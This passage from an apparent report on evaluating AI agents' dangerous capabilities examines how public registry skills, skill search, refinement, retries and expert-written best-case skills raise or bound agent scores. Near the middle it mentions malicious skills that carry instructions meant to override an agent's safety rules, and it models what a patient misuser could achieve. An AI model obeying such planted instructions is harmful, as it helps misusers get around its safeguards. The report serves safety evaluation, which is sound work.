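Skills added at most 20 points to Claude's score, and 3 points in the most realistic condition. The largest loss, 7.7 points, came from adding distractors. The curated skills were still on the machine and the agent had only a handful of descriptions to read, but it loaded all the curated skills in 31% of runs, down from 49% without distractors. Having to search as well lowered the score by only another 3.4 points.

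The third model, Kimi K2.5, scored 38.9% with curated skills, 33.5% when it had to search for them, 19.8% when they were removed and 21.8% with no skills. Kimi and Qwen, the two weaker models, thus scored below their no-skill baselines in the most realistic condition, where the curated skills were removed. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, while stronger ones ignore them. Consistent with that, Claude opened at least one skill in 16% of its runs in this condition, Kimi in 38% and Qwen in 55%.

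The losses are too small to be strong evidence that the skills did harm. Each pass rate is based on 252 runs, and if the runs were independent, the difference between two rates near 20% would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 3.6 points. Kimi lost 2.0 points and Qwen 0.8. Comparing the same tasks in both conditions reduces the error somewhat, but it is safer to conclude that general-purpose skills did not help these two models. Claude's remaining gain of 3.0 points could also be due to chance.

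### Letting the agent rewrite what it finds

Liu and colleagues then gave the agents a way to recover some of the loss, called query-specific refinement. The agent reads the task and all the retrieved skills, attempts the task, judges its attempt without access to the verifier, and writes a new set of skills from whatever proved useful. A fresh run then uses the rewritten skills.

With the curated skills in the collection, refinement raised Claude from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen from 26.7% to 30.8%, but lowered Kimi from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without them, Claude fell from 38.4% to 37.9% and the other two gained a few points. The researchers had another model rate how well the retrieved skills covered each task, from 1 to 5. For Claude, the average was 4.01 with the curated skills in the collection and 3.49 without them. They conclude that refinement amplifies what the skills already contain but can't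 supply what is missing.

The study also used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in system administration, programming and similar areas. It is a fairer test of public skills than SkillsBench, because its designers did not have skills in mind and no one has curated any for it. Claude passed 57.7% of runs with no skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% after refinement. In the same three conditions, Kimi passed 46.6%, 50.6% and 56.2%, and Qwen passed 44.7%, 44.2% and 49.1%.

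One of these tasks involves splitting a neural network's weights across several processors. The search returned two partly relevant skills. Claude loaded only one, and its solution failed whenever there was more than one processor. When it refined the skills, it combined the method for splitting the weights from one with a programming pattern from the other, and the new solution passed every test.

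Refinement also gives the agent a practice attempt at the task and instructs it to add anything it learned. No condition had the agent practice and take notes without retrieved skills, so the last 4.1 points of Claude's gain on Terminal-Bench could come from the practice, the skills or both. A safety evaluator doesn't need to separate them, since a user can have both.

In *SkillSeek*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same collection in a different harness with partial-credit scoring. Qwen3.5 scored 35.2% without skills, 42.0% with plain keyword search and 44.2% with a reimplementation of the refinement method. These gains of 6.8 and 9.0 points are close to the 6.2 and 10.3 points that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model, though the absolute scores in *SkillSeek* are much higher. On a small pool of 192 curated skills, however, refinement scored 7.3 points below the same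 search without it.

The SkillSeek tests also show how easily test conditions can change a result. Each main figure comes from one pass through the tasks, and Yang and colleagues treat gaps under two points as noise. But the same configuration scored 40.9% in their main experiment and 36.0% in a later one that ran more trials at once. That 4.9-point gap is almost as large as the 5.7 points that skills added in the main experiment.

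### An average user and a determined one

For Claude, a developer could report 38.4% or 40.1% as the realistic score. Either is a good estimate of how the agent performs when someone gives it a task and leaves it to find skills. Nobody curated the search results, the collection was large and messy, and the agent made the mistakes that a deployed agent would make. If anything, the score slightly overstates how much skills help, because SkillsBench's designers chose tasks that skills help with.

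The realistic score is much less informative about a user who is trying hard. In the condition that gave 40.1%, the snapshot contained all the curated skills. The agent averaged 55.4% when it loaded the curated skills for each task, about 15 points more than when it had to search for and select skills itself. A user can close much of that gap by reading some descriptions and typing the names of the best candidates as commands. The realistic score is therefore a loose lower bound on C*.

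A determined user can also try again. If an agent solves a task on 40% of independent attempts, three attempts give at least one success 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), which is enough for anyone who can recognize success. Refinement is cheap too. In the SkillSeek cost table, running Qwen3.5 on the 89 tasks cost $27.41 without skills and $51.30 with refinement, about 27 cents more per task.

A low score in realistic conditions is therefore a reason to worry less about accidents and casual misuse, but it can't support the argument that the agent would be unable to help a skilled and patient misuser cause harm.

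### Live services and recorded ones

Instead of using a snapshot, an evaluator can let the agent search the live registry on the day of the test. This covers skills the crawler missed and uses the registry's own search engine, but another evaluator can't repeat the test a month later. Designers of tool benchmarks faced this choice before people testing skills did, and have tried several compromises.

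An early benchmark called ToolBench had agents call real web services. *StableToolBench* (2024) placed a virtual server in front of those services to make results repeatable. The server looks for a stored response to the agent's request. If there is none, it calls the real service. If that is unavailable, it uses a language model to make up a plausible reply from the documentation. It then stores the new reply. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained a model to imitate more than 7,000 services.

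Other benchmarks use live services. Many recent agents reach external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for programs that offer tools to agents. The 527 tools in *LiveMCPBench* (2025) return current data from online sources. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) also calls live services, through 36 tool servers, but fixes each server's version and restarts the servers between runs.

A tool's behavior can change even when its version stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. The version numbers never changed, but 7 of the 59 tools began returning different answers, three of them after the researchers reinstalled the same versions.

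In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found much more change in tools that read live data. They recorded agents solving tasks on 121 live servers, then repeated 246 of the recordings, call by call, with no model involved. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the same result, and almost all the others worked but returned something different. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Tools for software developers matched their recordings 90% of the time, compared with 19% for science and health tools, so a live test would favor some subjects over others and vary from week to week.

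Because of this drift, Kamiński and colleagues score every model against the recordings. An agent can then use only results that the recordings contain. If it finds a good route that the original agent never took, its requests return errors and it fails. The researchers therefore describe their scores as lower bounds on capability.

A skill is easier to freeze than a server, since a copy of its folder is exact. But many skills tell the agent to use something outside the folder, such as the Geological Survey's streamflow records in the flood task, and a script may download the latest version of a library each time it runs. Freezing the registry doesn't freeze these outside sources. An evaluator can record their responses, which makes the test repeatable but lowers the score of any agent that does something unexpected. Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the connection open and accept that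 the responses may change. For an inability argument, the open connection is safer, with a recorded run added for comparing models.

### Errors that come with the copy

Some flaws in a snapshot make the agent score lower than it could with the live registry. This is dangerous for an inability argument, which uses low scores as evidence that the agent can't do something.

A frozen copy leaves out skills that failed to download, even though other people can still get them. License filters leave out more. Kang and colleagues lost 1,249 of their 22,795 skills to a license filter and another 1,319 to a language filter, but a misuser has no reason to care about redistribution rights and can read other languages or have the agent translate. An evaluator can avoid the filter losses by testing on a private, unfiltered copy and publishing only the permissively licensed part.

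Private skills are harder to deal with. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 crawl of two registries that collected 98,380 skills. The paper says the crawl left out private and unindexed repositories, skills that people share directly or use inside a company, and the platforms' official collections. The official collections are easy to add, but outsiders cannot know what a closed group shares, and a group with harmful aims has good reason to keep its best skills off public sites.

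Merging duplicates can raise or lower the score. In the SkillSeek tests, the largest losses came on tasks where the collection held a near-duplicate of the right skill and the search picked the near-duplicate, so removing near-duplicates helps the agent. But an evaluator who compares only the SKILL.md text may merge two folders whose scripts differ and discard the one that works.

Leaving broken items out of a sample raises its average quality. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, argues that studies of tool servers usually favor working ones, because they sample from popularity lists or repair a server until it starts. In Afsar's random draw of 400 servers, 58.8% of the tools lacked optional safety annotations, against 41.5% in a curated sample. Dropping broken skills from a snapshot similarly makes ordinary use look more successful than it is, since real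 users waste time on them, but it makes little difference to the best score a careful user can reach.

Moderation can make a frozen copy differ from the set of skills people can use. If moderators remove a skill before the crawl, the copy lacks it, but people who already installed it still have it, so the agent's score is too low. If they remove it after the crawl, the copy contains a skill that new users can't easily get, so the score may be too high for them. The removed skills may include those most relevant to dangerous tasks, so evaluators should keep them in the copy and report the result with and without them.

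Some of the removed skills were malicious. The researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills in the January crawl by running suspicious candidates in isolated containers, and the registries removed all of them after being notified. At the same rate, a copy of 34,198 skills would contain about 55. Malicious skills usually lower the score by distracting the agent or breaking the run, but some carry instructions meant to override the agent's safety rules. On a harmful task, these could raise the score by making the model less likely to refuse. Either way, evaluators need to run a snapshot the way the researchers ran their candidates, with fake passwords and keys on the machine and a log of all network traffic.

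### Skills published after the tasks

A snapshot can also contain solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, and this becomes more likely the longer the tasks have been public when the snapshot is taken. Suppose a benchmark publishes a task in February, and in April someone who has solved it publishes the solution as a skill. A snapshot taken in May contains that skill. If the agent finds it, the score rises as it would if a curated skill had leaked the solution.

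Like agents that install public skills, web-search agents can come across benchmark answers during a test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this contamination: search results that reveal which benchmark a question belongs to, pages that discuss the question, and pages that give both the question and its answer. The third could be worse in a skill registry than on the web, because the agent can run a script that carries out the solution.

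The obvious defense is to remove every skill that first appeared after the task became public. This also removes legitimate new skills, which count toward C*, so it lowers the score. Running the test both with and without the later skills gives a range, and the evaluator can then read the later skills that the agent opened in successful runs. Since an author can backdate files, the evaluator's own older snapshots are better evidence of when a skill existed than the date on the skill.

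Text matching catches leaks that copy wording closely. Kang and colleagues discard a test question if more than 10% of its three-word sequences also occur in the skill it is meant to call for, and an evaluator could compare tasks with a whole snapshot the same way. This would miss paraphrases and scripts. The same problem affects the condition in which Liu, Ji and colleagues removed the curated skills, because any reworded versions of those skills would have stayed in the collection and raised the score.

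Keeping some tasks private works better. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks, split at random into a public half and a private half. If agents start to do much better on the public half, leaked answers are the likely reason. Developers who test for dangerous capabilities often keep their tasks private, but a task adapted from a public exercise may already have solutions in a registry.

### What to write down

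Kamiński and colleagues give a good illustration of why the record matters. Their main test offers each agent the tools it needs and a few others. When they instead had a search engine pick eight tools from the full catalog of 1,168, four models lost between 16 and 23 points, because the search found every necessary tool for only 48% of the tasks. They conclude that a pass rate is uninterpretable without a statement of how the agent got its tools. For a test against a registry snapshot, another evaluator would need at least the following:

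- the registries and repositories crawled, the queries used, and the start and end dates
- the number of skills lost at each stage, with a list of failed downloads and a reason for every deliberate removal
- for each skill, its source, the exact version, the date it first appeared and a hash of the complete folder, plus one hash for the whole snapshot
- the search engine's settings, including which text it indexed, the embedding model, the weights and the number of results, and the full text of any finder skill
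- the model version, harness version, system prompt, permissions, time and turn limits, number of trials run at once, and the rule for runs that crash
- the outside services that skills could reach, with the recorded responses or the dates of the live calls, and the versions of any downloaded libraries
- the date on which each task became public, if it did, and the skills excluded as leaks
- for every run, the queries, the skills that the agent saw and opened, and the result

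If a skill is too dangerous to share or its license doesn't allow sharing, the evaluator can publish its address and hash instead of its files. Anyone who still has a copy can then check that it matches the evaluator's.

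## How can evaluators find the strongest set of existing skills?

A snapshot fixes which skills are available, but the evaluator still has to find the set that gives the agent its highest score. The 34,198 skills that Liu and colleagues collected make about 585 million pairs and about 3.9 × 10²⁰ sets of five. A run in the SkillSeek experiments cost about 31 cents per task. At that price, running one task once with each skill alone would cost about $10,500, and running it once with each pair would cost about $180 million.

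Luck is a problem even when evaluators test skills one at a time. Suppose an agent passes a task 20% of the time, whichever skill it has installed. If it attempts the task three times with each of the 34,198 skills in the collection, it would pass all three times with about 270 of them (34,198 × 0.2³). Any search that keeps the best of many results will pick up lucky ones, so the evaluator has to rerun the winners and report the new scores.

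### Installing everything

Evaluators can't avoid the search by installing the whole collection. At 50 to 100 tokens per skill, the names and descriptions alone would take 1.7 to 3.4 million tokens, more than a one-million-token context window can hold.

Smaller libraries do fit, but agents get worse at choosing the right skill as the library grows. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a test from *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026). The model picked the right skill 96 to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills in the library, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The library size at which accuracy drops depends partly on how similar the skills are, and organizing them into a hierarchy delays the drop.

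Extra skills can also lower the score. In *SkillMOO*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM-5 on the 16 software tasks in SkillsBench with stricter tests. The model passed 21% of runs without skills and 14% with the skills that the benchmark supplies. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) cites earlier findings that irrelevant text distracts language models and that they can overlook material in the middle of a long input, which may partly explain the drop.

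With skills from a public registry, C(S) can fall as S grows, and the best set for any one task is probably small. When Gong and colleagues searched for better sets, the ones they found averaged 1.7 skills, compared with 2.6 in the original sets. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), by contrast, scores rose steadily as the library grew to about 200 skills, then flattened without falling. That result may not hold for public registries, which contain thousands of near-duplicates of uneven quality, because the researchers produced the library with one method and kept its categories balanced.

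### Narrowing the field

An evaluator can discard most of a registry before running anything. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) narrowed 37,596 public skills by subject in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. For each of 23 SkillsBench tasks, a keyword search picked 200 candidates, a search by meaning cut these to 50, and a language model read those and ranked its top five. They then ran each of the five three times in three configurations.

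In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and configuration, the top-ranked skill did worse than one ranked below it. One task involved putting laboratory results into consistent units. The top-ranked skill could convert units only if the agent already knew the original unit, and working that out was the hard part of the task. The second-ranked skill had guidance on standardizing units and removing incomplete records.

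Cheng and colleagues then reranked the same five candidates by how many of the task's required operations each one supported. This raised the top pick's pass rate by 4.4 to 5.8 points, depending on the configuration. Each rate comes from 69 runs, so the gain is only three or four passes. Running all five candidates is safer than relying on either ranking.

Filtering by subject misses skills that help with a task but don't resemble it. Cheng and colleagues also dropped about 49,000 listings with fewer than 100 downloads. That makes sense in a study of typical use, but a misuser can install a skill that few others have downloaded.

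Evaluators can also sort skills by the system access they use, since many dangerous tasks need a shell, a network connection or stored passwords. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, mainly by having a language model read every file in each skill. It found evidence of shell commands in 50% of listings, file reading in 35%, file writing in 31%, network use in 31% and access to credentials in 13%. Evaluators can't rely on skill authors' declarations for this information, because only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared any tools, and 59% of those 770 understated what their files could do.

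A skill's system access is more useful for deciding what to test first than for excluding skills. If the same 31% of Liu and colleagues' collection used the network, keeping only those skills would still leave 56 million pairs. Excluding the rest could also remove the skill that matters. In the cookbook example, adding *kitchen-units* to *card-reader* raised the score from 30 to 55, even though *kitchen-units* is a table that needs no system access.

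The search should include skills written for harmful ends, even if the registry has flagged them. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and manually confirmed 400 as malicious. Platform labels cover far more skills; for example, in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), more than 30% of 26,502 ClawHub skills carried a suspicious or malicious label.

Those figures mainly concern skills that attack the person who installs them. Skills that openly offer to help with harmful acts matter more for a capability search, and neither figure shows how many there are. The HarmfulSkillBench benchmark collects such skills from real marketplaces. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui et al., 2026) filtered them out of a collection of 175,891 skills because it studied hidden risks.

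### Adding one skill at a time

A *greedy search* tests each candidate alone, keeps the best, tests every remaining candidate alongside it, and continues until nothing raises the score. In the cookbook example it picks card-reader (30), then kitchen-units (55), then *book-layout* (90), and stops because *house-style* would lower the score to 70. That takes ten tests, while four skills make 16 possible sets. The saving is much larger with more candidates:

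| Candidates | Pairs | Sets of five | Sets that a greedy search tries, up to five skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34,198 | 585 million | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 170,980 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 2.5 billion | 990 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2.1 million | 240 |

Greedy search finds the best set in the cookbook example, but it won't always. *SKILL0* (2026), a paper on training models to absorb the content of skills, gives a guarantee that depends on diminishing returns. If adding a skill to a small set always gains at least α times as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the small one, for some α above 0 and up to 1, greedy search reaches at least 1 − e^(−α) of the best possible score.

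Even with α = 1, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 63% of the maximum. If it stopped at 40, the true maximum could be 63, which is above the cookbook threshold of 60. Kitchen-units adds nothing to the empty set but 25 points to a set that contains card-reader. No positive α satisfies the condition in that case, so there is no guarantee.

The search fails when two skills are useful only together. Suppose the registry had split card-reader into one skill that straightens scans and another that reads only straightened scans. Neither would raise the score alone, so a greedy search would start with book-layout, at 15, and might never try the pair. This matters most when two skills are harmless separately but dangerous together.

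An evaluator can also start with a large set and remove skills. *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method because testing every combination is impractical. It removes each skill in turn and measures the change in performance on a set of development tasks. In the cookbook example, removing house-style from the set of four raises the score from 70 to 90. Each round needs only one test per skill. But if two skills do the same job, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both look useless.

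### Searching on practice tasks

If an evaluator picks the set of skills that scores best and reports its score on the same tasks, that score will tend to be inflated by luck. One way to avoid this is to search for the set on development tasks and score it on different ones.

In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of 103 short rules that an agent had learned from earlier tasks. They made 12 random subsets, including each rule with probability 0.4, and ran GPT-5.1 with each subset on 15 development tasks, for 180 runs in total. For each rule and task, they subtracted the pass rate without the rule from the pass rate with it. For a new task, they dropped the rules that appeared to hurt on the most similar development tasks.

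On 417 separate test tasks, the agent scored 52.5% with no rules, 49.9% with the original library and 66.4% with the new method. The 2.6-point drop with the original library is only about 11 tasks and could be chance. The new method's score also reflects five hand-written templates and some rewritten rules. Wang and colleagues added the parts one by one on an easier test set of 168 tasks, where choosing rules for each task contributed about half of the 15.5-point gain.

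They also report that over 90% of the rules helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Each estimate compares about five runs with seven, which gives a standard error of up to 29 points, so luck could explain much of that spread. Their control is more convincing, because the score fell by 4.7 points when they dropped the rules with the best estimates instead of the worst.

At 31 cents a run, 180 runs cost about $55. The method needs a shortlist, though, because it couldn't estimate the effects of 34,198 skills from so few runs. It also needs development tasks that resemble the real one.

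Wang and colleagues choose a different set for each task, which suits a misuser who has one goal in mind. Writing Cₜ(S) for the score on task t with set S, over n tasks:

(1/n) Σₜ max_S Cₜ(S) ≥ max_S (1/n) Σₜ Cₜ(S)

The left side is the average score when each task uses its own best set of skills, and the right side is the highest average score that any single set achieves across all tasks. An evaluator who looks for one strong set for the whole suite gets the lower score.

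Gong and colleagues also search separately for each task. They start with four subsets of the task's supplied skills, test them, and give the results to a second agent that removes, replaces, adds, reorders or rewrites skills. The search runs for three generations, and the best candidates from each go through to the next. Across the 16 tasks, this raised the average pass rate from 14% with the original skills to 39%. It cost $1.76 to $13.73 per task on the 12 tasks that at least one method solved. In their log of successful and unsuccessful edits, removing skills raised the pass rate in 13 of 16 cases, while adding skills raised it in none of the nine cases.

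This search used each task's own tests, and Gong and colleagues did not check whether the improved sets help on other tasks. The result is realistic for a misuser who can see whether an attempt worked and try again, but it overstates what a misuser with a single attempt could do. Some of the gain comes from rewriting skills rather than finding the best existing ones.

### Letting the agent or an expert choose

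The search that takes the least effort is to let the agent find the skills itself, as in the refinement experiments by Liu and colleagues. They also tested a version that improved each retrieved skill without showing the agent the task. This changed Claude's score by between −1.0 and +1.9 points across three test conditions, so most of the benefit of refinement depends on seeing the task.

An agent can also fail to open a skill that would help. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) tested this on 177 tasks, each with one relevant skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened that skill on 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. Once it had opened the skill, it followed the instructions about equally well in both harnesses. In a capability search, evaluators can remove this source of failure by having the harness insert the skill's text.

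Experts can spot a useful skill even when its description is unhelpful, and they know which steps of a dangerous task are hardest. But their time is expensive, and they have to guess what a particular model lacks. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the skills that came with the benchmark scored 2.9 points higher than the reranked automatic choice in one configuration, the same in another and 1.5 points lower in the third.

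A skill that looks right to an expert can lower an agent's score. Cheng and colleagues describe an exam-scheduling task on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without skills and timed out in all three with them, because the skills favored a method that the agent couldn't get to work. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills* also reports that choosing the right skill doesn't guarantee success, and that related skills sometimes help. Evaluators should treat an expert's picks as candidates to test, and repeat the search for each new model and harness.

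### A fixed budget for the misuser

Since no search can try everything, the evaluator has to decide how much effort to assume a misuser will make. A study led by Princeton researchers offers a way to do this. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an imagined adversary 8 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The adversary could use that budget to improve an agent in five ways:

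- making repeated attempts at a task
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- revising the prompt after a failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successes
- revising the agent's workflow

The researchers used 90 capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high school students, with 54 for development and 36 for testing. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test exercises in a single attempt. The best method within the budget, revising the prompt between attempts, raised this to above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

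Part of that gain comes from allowing more than one attempt. The measure for this is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has run a task k₀ times and passed c times, then

pass@k = 1 − (k₀ − c choose k) / (k₀ choose k)

The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the k₀ all failed. The final score is the average pass@k over all tasks. Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times, so a task with three passes has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@5 of 84%.

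The formula gives zero for any task that the agent never solved, which can badly understate the risk. By the earlier calculation for failed runs, 12 failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%. At that rate, the agent would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Pass@k also assumes that the misuser can recognize success and start again from the same point. Wei and colleagues call such settings non-stateful, and give the example of analyzing a program on one's own machine. In stateful settings, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures, they count only the first attempt. Evaluators should report both pass@k and the first-attempt success rate, since many real targets react to failed attempts.

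The size of the improvement probably won't carry over to current systems. The study used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and a model that already solves 80% of the exercises can't improve by 40%. In later work, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 30.2% to 41.0% on their harder test set and GPT-5.4's from 81.1% to 85.4%. That test set covers everyday app tasks, so these results don't show how much a current model would gain in offensive security.

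Wei and colleagues also ruled out outside help, including anything like a public skill, because they wanted to measure the risk from the model itself. For an agent that can install skills, choosing a skill set is another way to spend the same budget. With a shortlist of 50 skills and ten development tasks, a greedy search for up to five skills needs 2,400 runs. Scoring the best set found ten times on each of 40 held-out tasks needs 400 more. At 31 cents a run, the total is about $860, though dangerous-capability tasks often take longer and cost more.

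Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and showing that it has levelled off. An evaluator searching for skills can apply this by plotting the best held-out score against the money spent. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, someone misusing the agent with a slightly larger budget would probably do better. A flat curve is more reassuring, but a greedy search can level off before it has tested two skills that help only when used together.

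The best score from any of these searches is therefore a lower bound on what the agent could reach with the skills in the snapshot. A result such as "no set scored above 55" is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the evaluators searched. Evaluators should also report the size of the collection, how they made the shortlist, how many sets they tried, the number of runs and attempts allowed, the total cost and the hours of expert time. Readers can then judge whether a real misuser would be likely to try harder.

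## Can skills written by the evaluators give an upper bound?

Even a thorough search of a registry gives only a lower bound, because somebody may find a better set or publish a better skill. An evaluator can also try to get an upper bound by writing a *best-case skill*, one meant to help the agent as much as the test rules allow. The argument is that if the agent fails even with the best skill an expert can write, it will fail with anything a stranger publishes. If W is the best-case skill, the claim is that C* ≤ C(W). If that holds, a C(W) below the threshold θ would be enough for an inability argument.

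Having an expert write the skills would avoid two problems with searching for them. The expert can write skills that nobody has published yet, and can put the work of several skills into one folder, so the evaluators don't have to test millions of combinations.

The cookbook example shows how the argument can fail. On release day, before *kitchen-units* exists, the agent scores 40 with the best set of public skills. Suppose an expert spends 40 hours writing a skill with a better transcription script and a page template, and the agent reaches 55. The threshold is 60, so the developer releases the agent. Three weeks later a home baker publishes *kitchen-units*, which includes a table of weights, and the agent scores 90 with the three public skills together. The expert knew more than the baker about almost everything but had not thought to include such a table.

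The argument needs four things to be true:

- the expert can write skills at least as good as any outside author's
- the test tasks are representative of the harmful ones
- the model is trying
- no technique that appears later beats the skill

### Is the expert the best author?

Dong and colleagues treat curated skills as an upper bound, which is valid only if nobody can write better ones. In two relevant studies, agents wrote skills by trial and error for 83 of the SkillsBench tasks.

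*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started from a training version of each task. An agent organized four attempts at it, each with a different strategy, and wrote a skill from the differences between the passes and the failures. Fresh agents then tried the skill, and the first agent fixed whatever had misled them. On a held-out version of each task, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.9% of runs without skills, 43.6% with the curated skills and 56.8% with the evolved ones.

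*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also let the agent revise its own procedure for writing skills. GPT-6 Luna passed 45.5% of runs without skills, 56.4% with curated skills and 60.7% with evolved ones. The most worrying result for an evaluator is that, with evolved skills, the model passed 30.5% of runs on 19 tasks that it never passed alone or with curated skills. Luck explains little of this, since the model passed only 1.1% of runs on those tasks with skills it wrote without any trial runs. A developer who treated the curated-skill score as an upper bound would have estimated a 0% pass rate on those 19 tasks.

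Neither curated nor evolved skills were best in every field. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the model passed 24 of 35 runs with curated skills and 18 with evolved skills, the same as with no skills. In mathematics, evolved skills scored 92% and curated skills 40%. Using the better kind of skill in each of the eight fields would give about 65% overall, higher than either kind alone. The ranking also depended on the model. SkillEvolver's skills beat the curated ones by 13 points with Opus 4.6, but fell 1.9 points short of them when Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-6 Luna. An evaluator who wants an upper bound should use skills from several kinds of author and keep the best result.

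These comparisons favor the agents, which practiced on a version of the same task and saw whether they had passed, while the curated skills came from people working independently of the benchmark. An expert writing a best-case skill would get the same feedback as the agents and might well beat them. The number of attempts seems to matter as much as who writes the skill. Tao and colleagues varied the number of candidate skills the agent could try on a subset of tasks where their method was already known to help. The pass rate was 12.5% without a skill, 47.5% after one candidate and 82.5% after eight, and it rose each time the number of candidates doubled.

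Evaluators can also invite outsiders to compete with them. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened two capture-the-flag competitions to AI teams and paid $7,500 in bounties. The AI teams placed in the top 5% of 400 teams in one and the top 10% of 8,000 in the other. Petrov and Volkov propose bounties as a complement to in-house work because earlier evaluations badly underestimated what AI systems could do. Bounties could also work for skills, with a prize for anyone whose skills outperform the evaluators' own.

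Skills written by a few in-house experts give an upper bound only if those experts are clearly better than outside authors or have more time and information. Suppose n in-house authors and k outside authors are equally able and each write one skill. Each author is equally likely to have written the best one, so the chance that it came from an outsider is k / (n + k). With 5 in-house authors and 95 outsiders, that is 95%, although the outsider's skill may be only slightly better than the best in-house one.

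### Skills that contain the answer

A skill that contains too much information, though, makes the test worthless. Suppose the expert's skill includes a finished transcription of all 100 recipe cards, with metric quantities. Every agent would score 100, even one that can't read handwriting. Li and colleagues call this a "hidden answer key". The resulting ceiling is safe, but it puts every agent above the threshold. Failing even with the answers would be strong evidence that an agent lacks the ability, but few agents will fail.

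Evaluators therefore have to restrict what goes into the skill. Each restriction makes the test more informative but the score less certain to be an upper bound.

The most basic restriction is to write the skill using development tasks and score it on held-out ones. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six methods of producing skills on six benchmarks, always with the same model. Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 improved the score on the tasks used to write them. On new tasks of the same kind, 5 of those 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. In one case, the agent was instructed to create a summary file when the task required one, and an edit changed the instruction so that it applied to every task. Success rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 points on the test tasks.

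Held-out scoring can understate the danger from a misuser with a single target, who doesn't need a skill that works on anything else. Piao and colleagues also tried having the model write a new skill for each task. The model could read the task's prompt, input files and documentation, but not its reference solution or grading code. This method beat the best of the others on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Some of that gain may come from a check and one retry that the other methods didn't include.

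Another remedy is to ban task-specific values. *SkillRevise* (2026) allows a draft to use details of the current task, but the finished skill must tell the agent to look up or check paths, formats and values. Zhang and colleagues sort the constants in a training task into those that hold for every version and those that vary. A separate agent, which hasn't seen the skill-writing agent's reasoning, then looks for copied values. Neither method rules out leaks. *SkillRevise* reports that a manual audit of its finished skills found no leaked answers, but acknowledges that the audit can't prove every draft was clean. It adds that feedback from the verifier can push a skill toward whatever that verifier happens to check.

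The ban also excludes single-target skills, such as the exploit script mentioned earlier, so the score is not an upper bound on what an agent can do with them. Evaluators have to search registries for these skills separately.

Capping the skill's length probably does little to reduce how much it helps. In SkillsBench, skills raised scores by 19.0 points on tasks where they were compact, 21.5 where they were standard length, 14.5 where they were detailed and 0.7 where they were comprehensive. Each group contained different tasks, so length may not explain the differences, but there is little sign that a short limit would stop an expert from writing an effective skill. A length cap won't prevent a skill from giving away a task's answer, since even one line can contain a password. A cap on author hours is more useful, because evaluators can compare it with the time that an outside author might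 spend.

### How much help does the agent need?

A single best-case score hides how much help it took to get there. Evaluators can instead report a curve of scores against help, ending with the full answer. For the cookbook agent, with invented numbers:

| Help given | Author hours | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| General notes on digitizing recipes | 2 | 20 |
| Transcription script and page template | 40 | 55 |
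| The same, plus a list of words that the agent misread on these cards | 45 | 75 |
| Finished transcription of all 100 cards | 60 | 100 |

The score crosses 60 only when the author has looked at the test cards. That is better news for the developer than if it had crossed 60 at two hours. But if the score had climbed steeply up to the 40-hour mark, another 20 hours of work without looking at the test cards might have been enough to cross 60.

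An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), tried to measure help in order to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless failure. A human expert helped an agent through a task, and the researchers counted the help in *bits*. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so a choice between two options takes one bit.

Suppose the cookbook agent gets stuck three times. It proposes 8 readings of a smudged line, then 4 ways to convert a cup of flour, then 8 ways to build the index, and each time an expert picks the best one. The expert supplies 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 bits of information. If only one option is right each time and the agent would otherwise pick at random, it would succeed alone with probability 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%.

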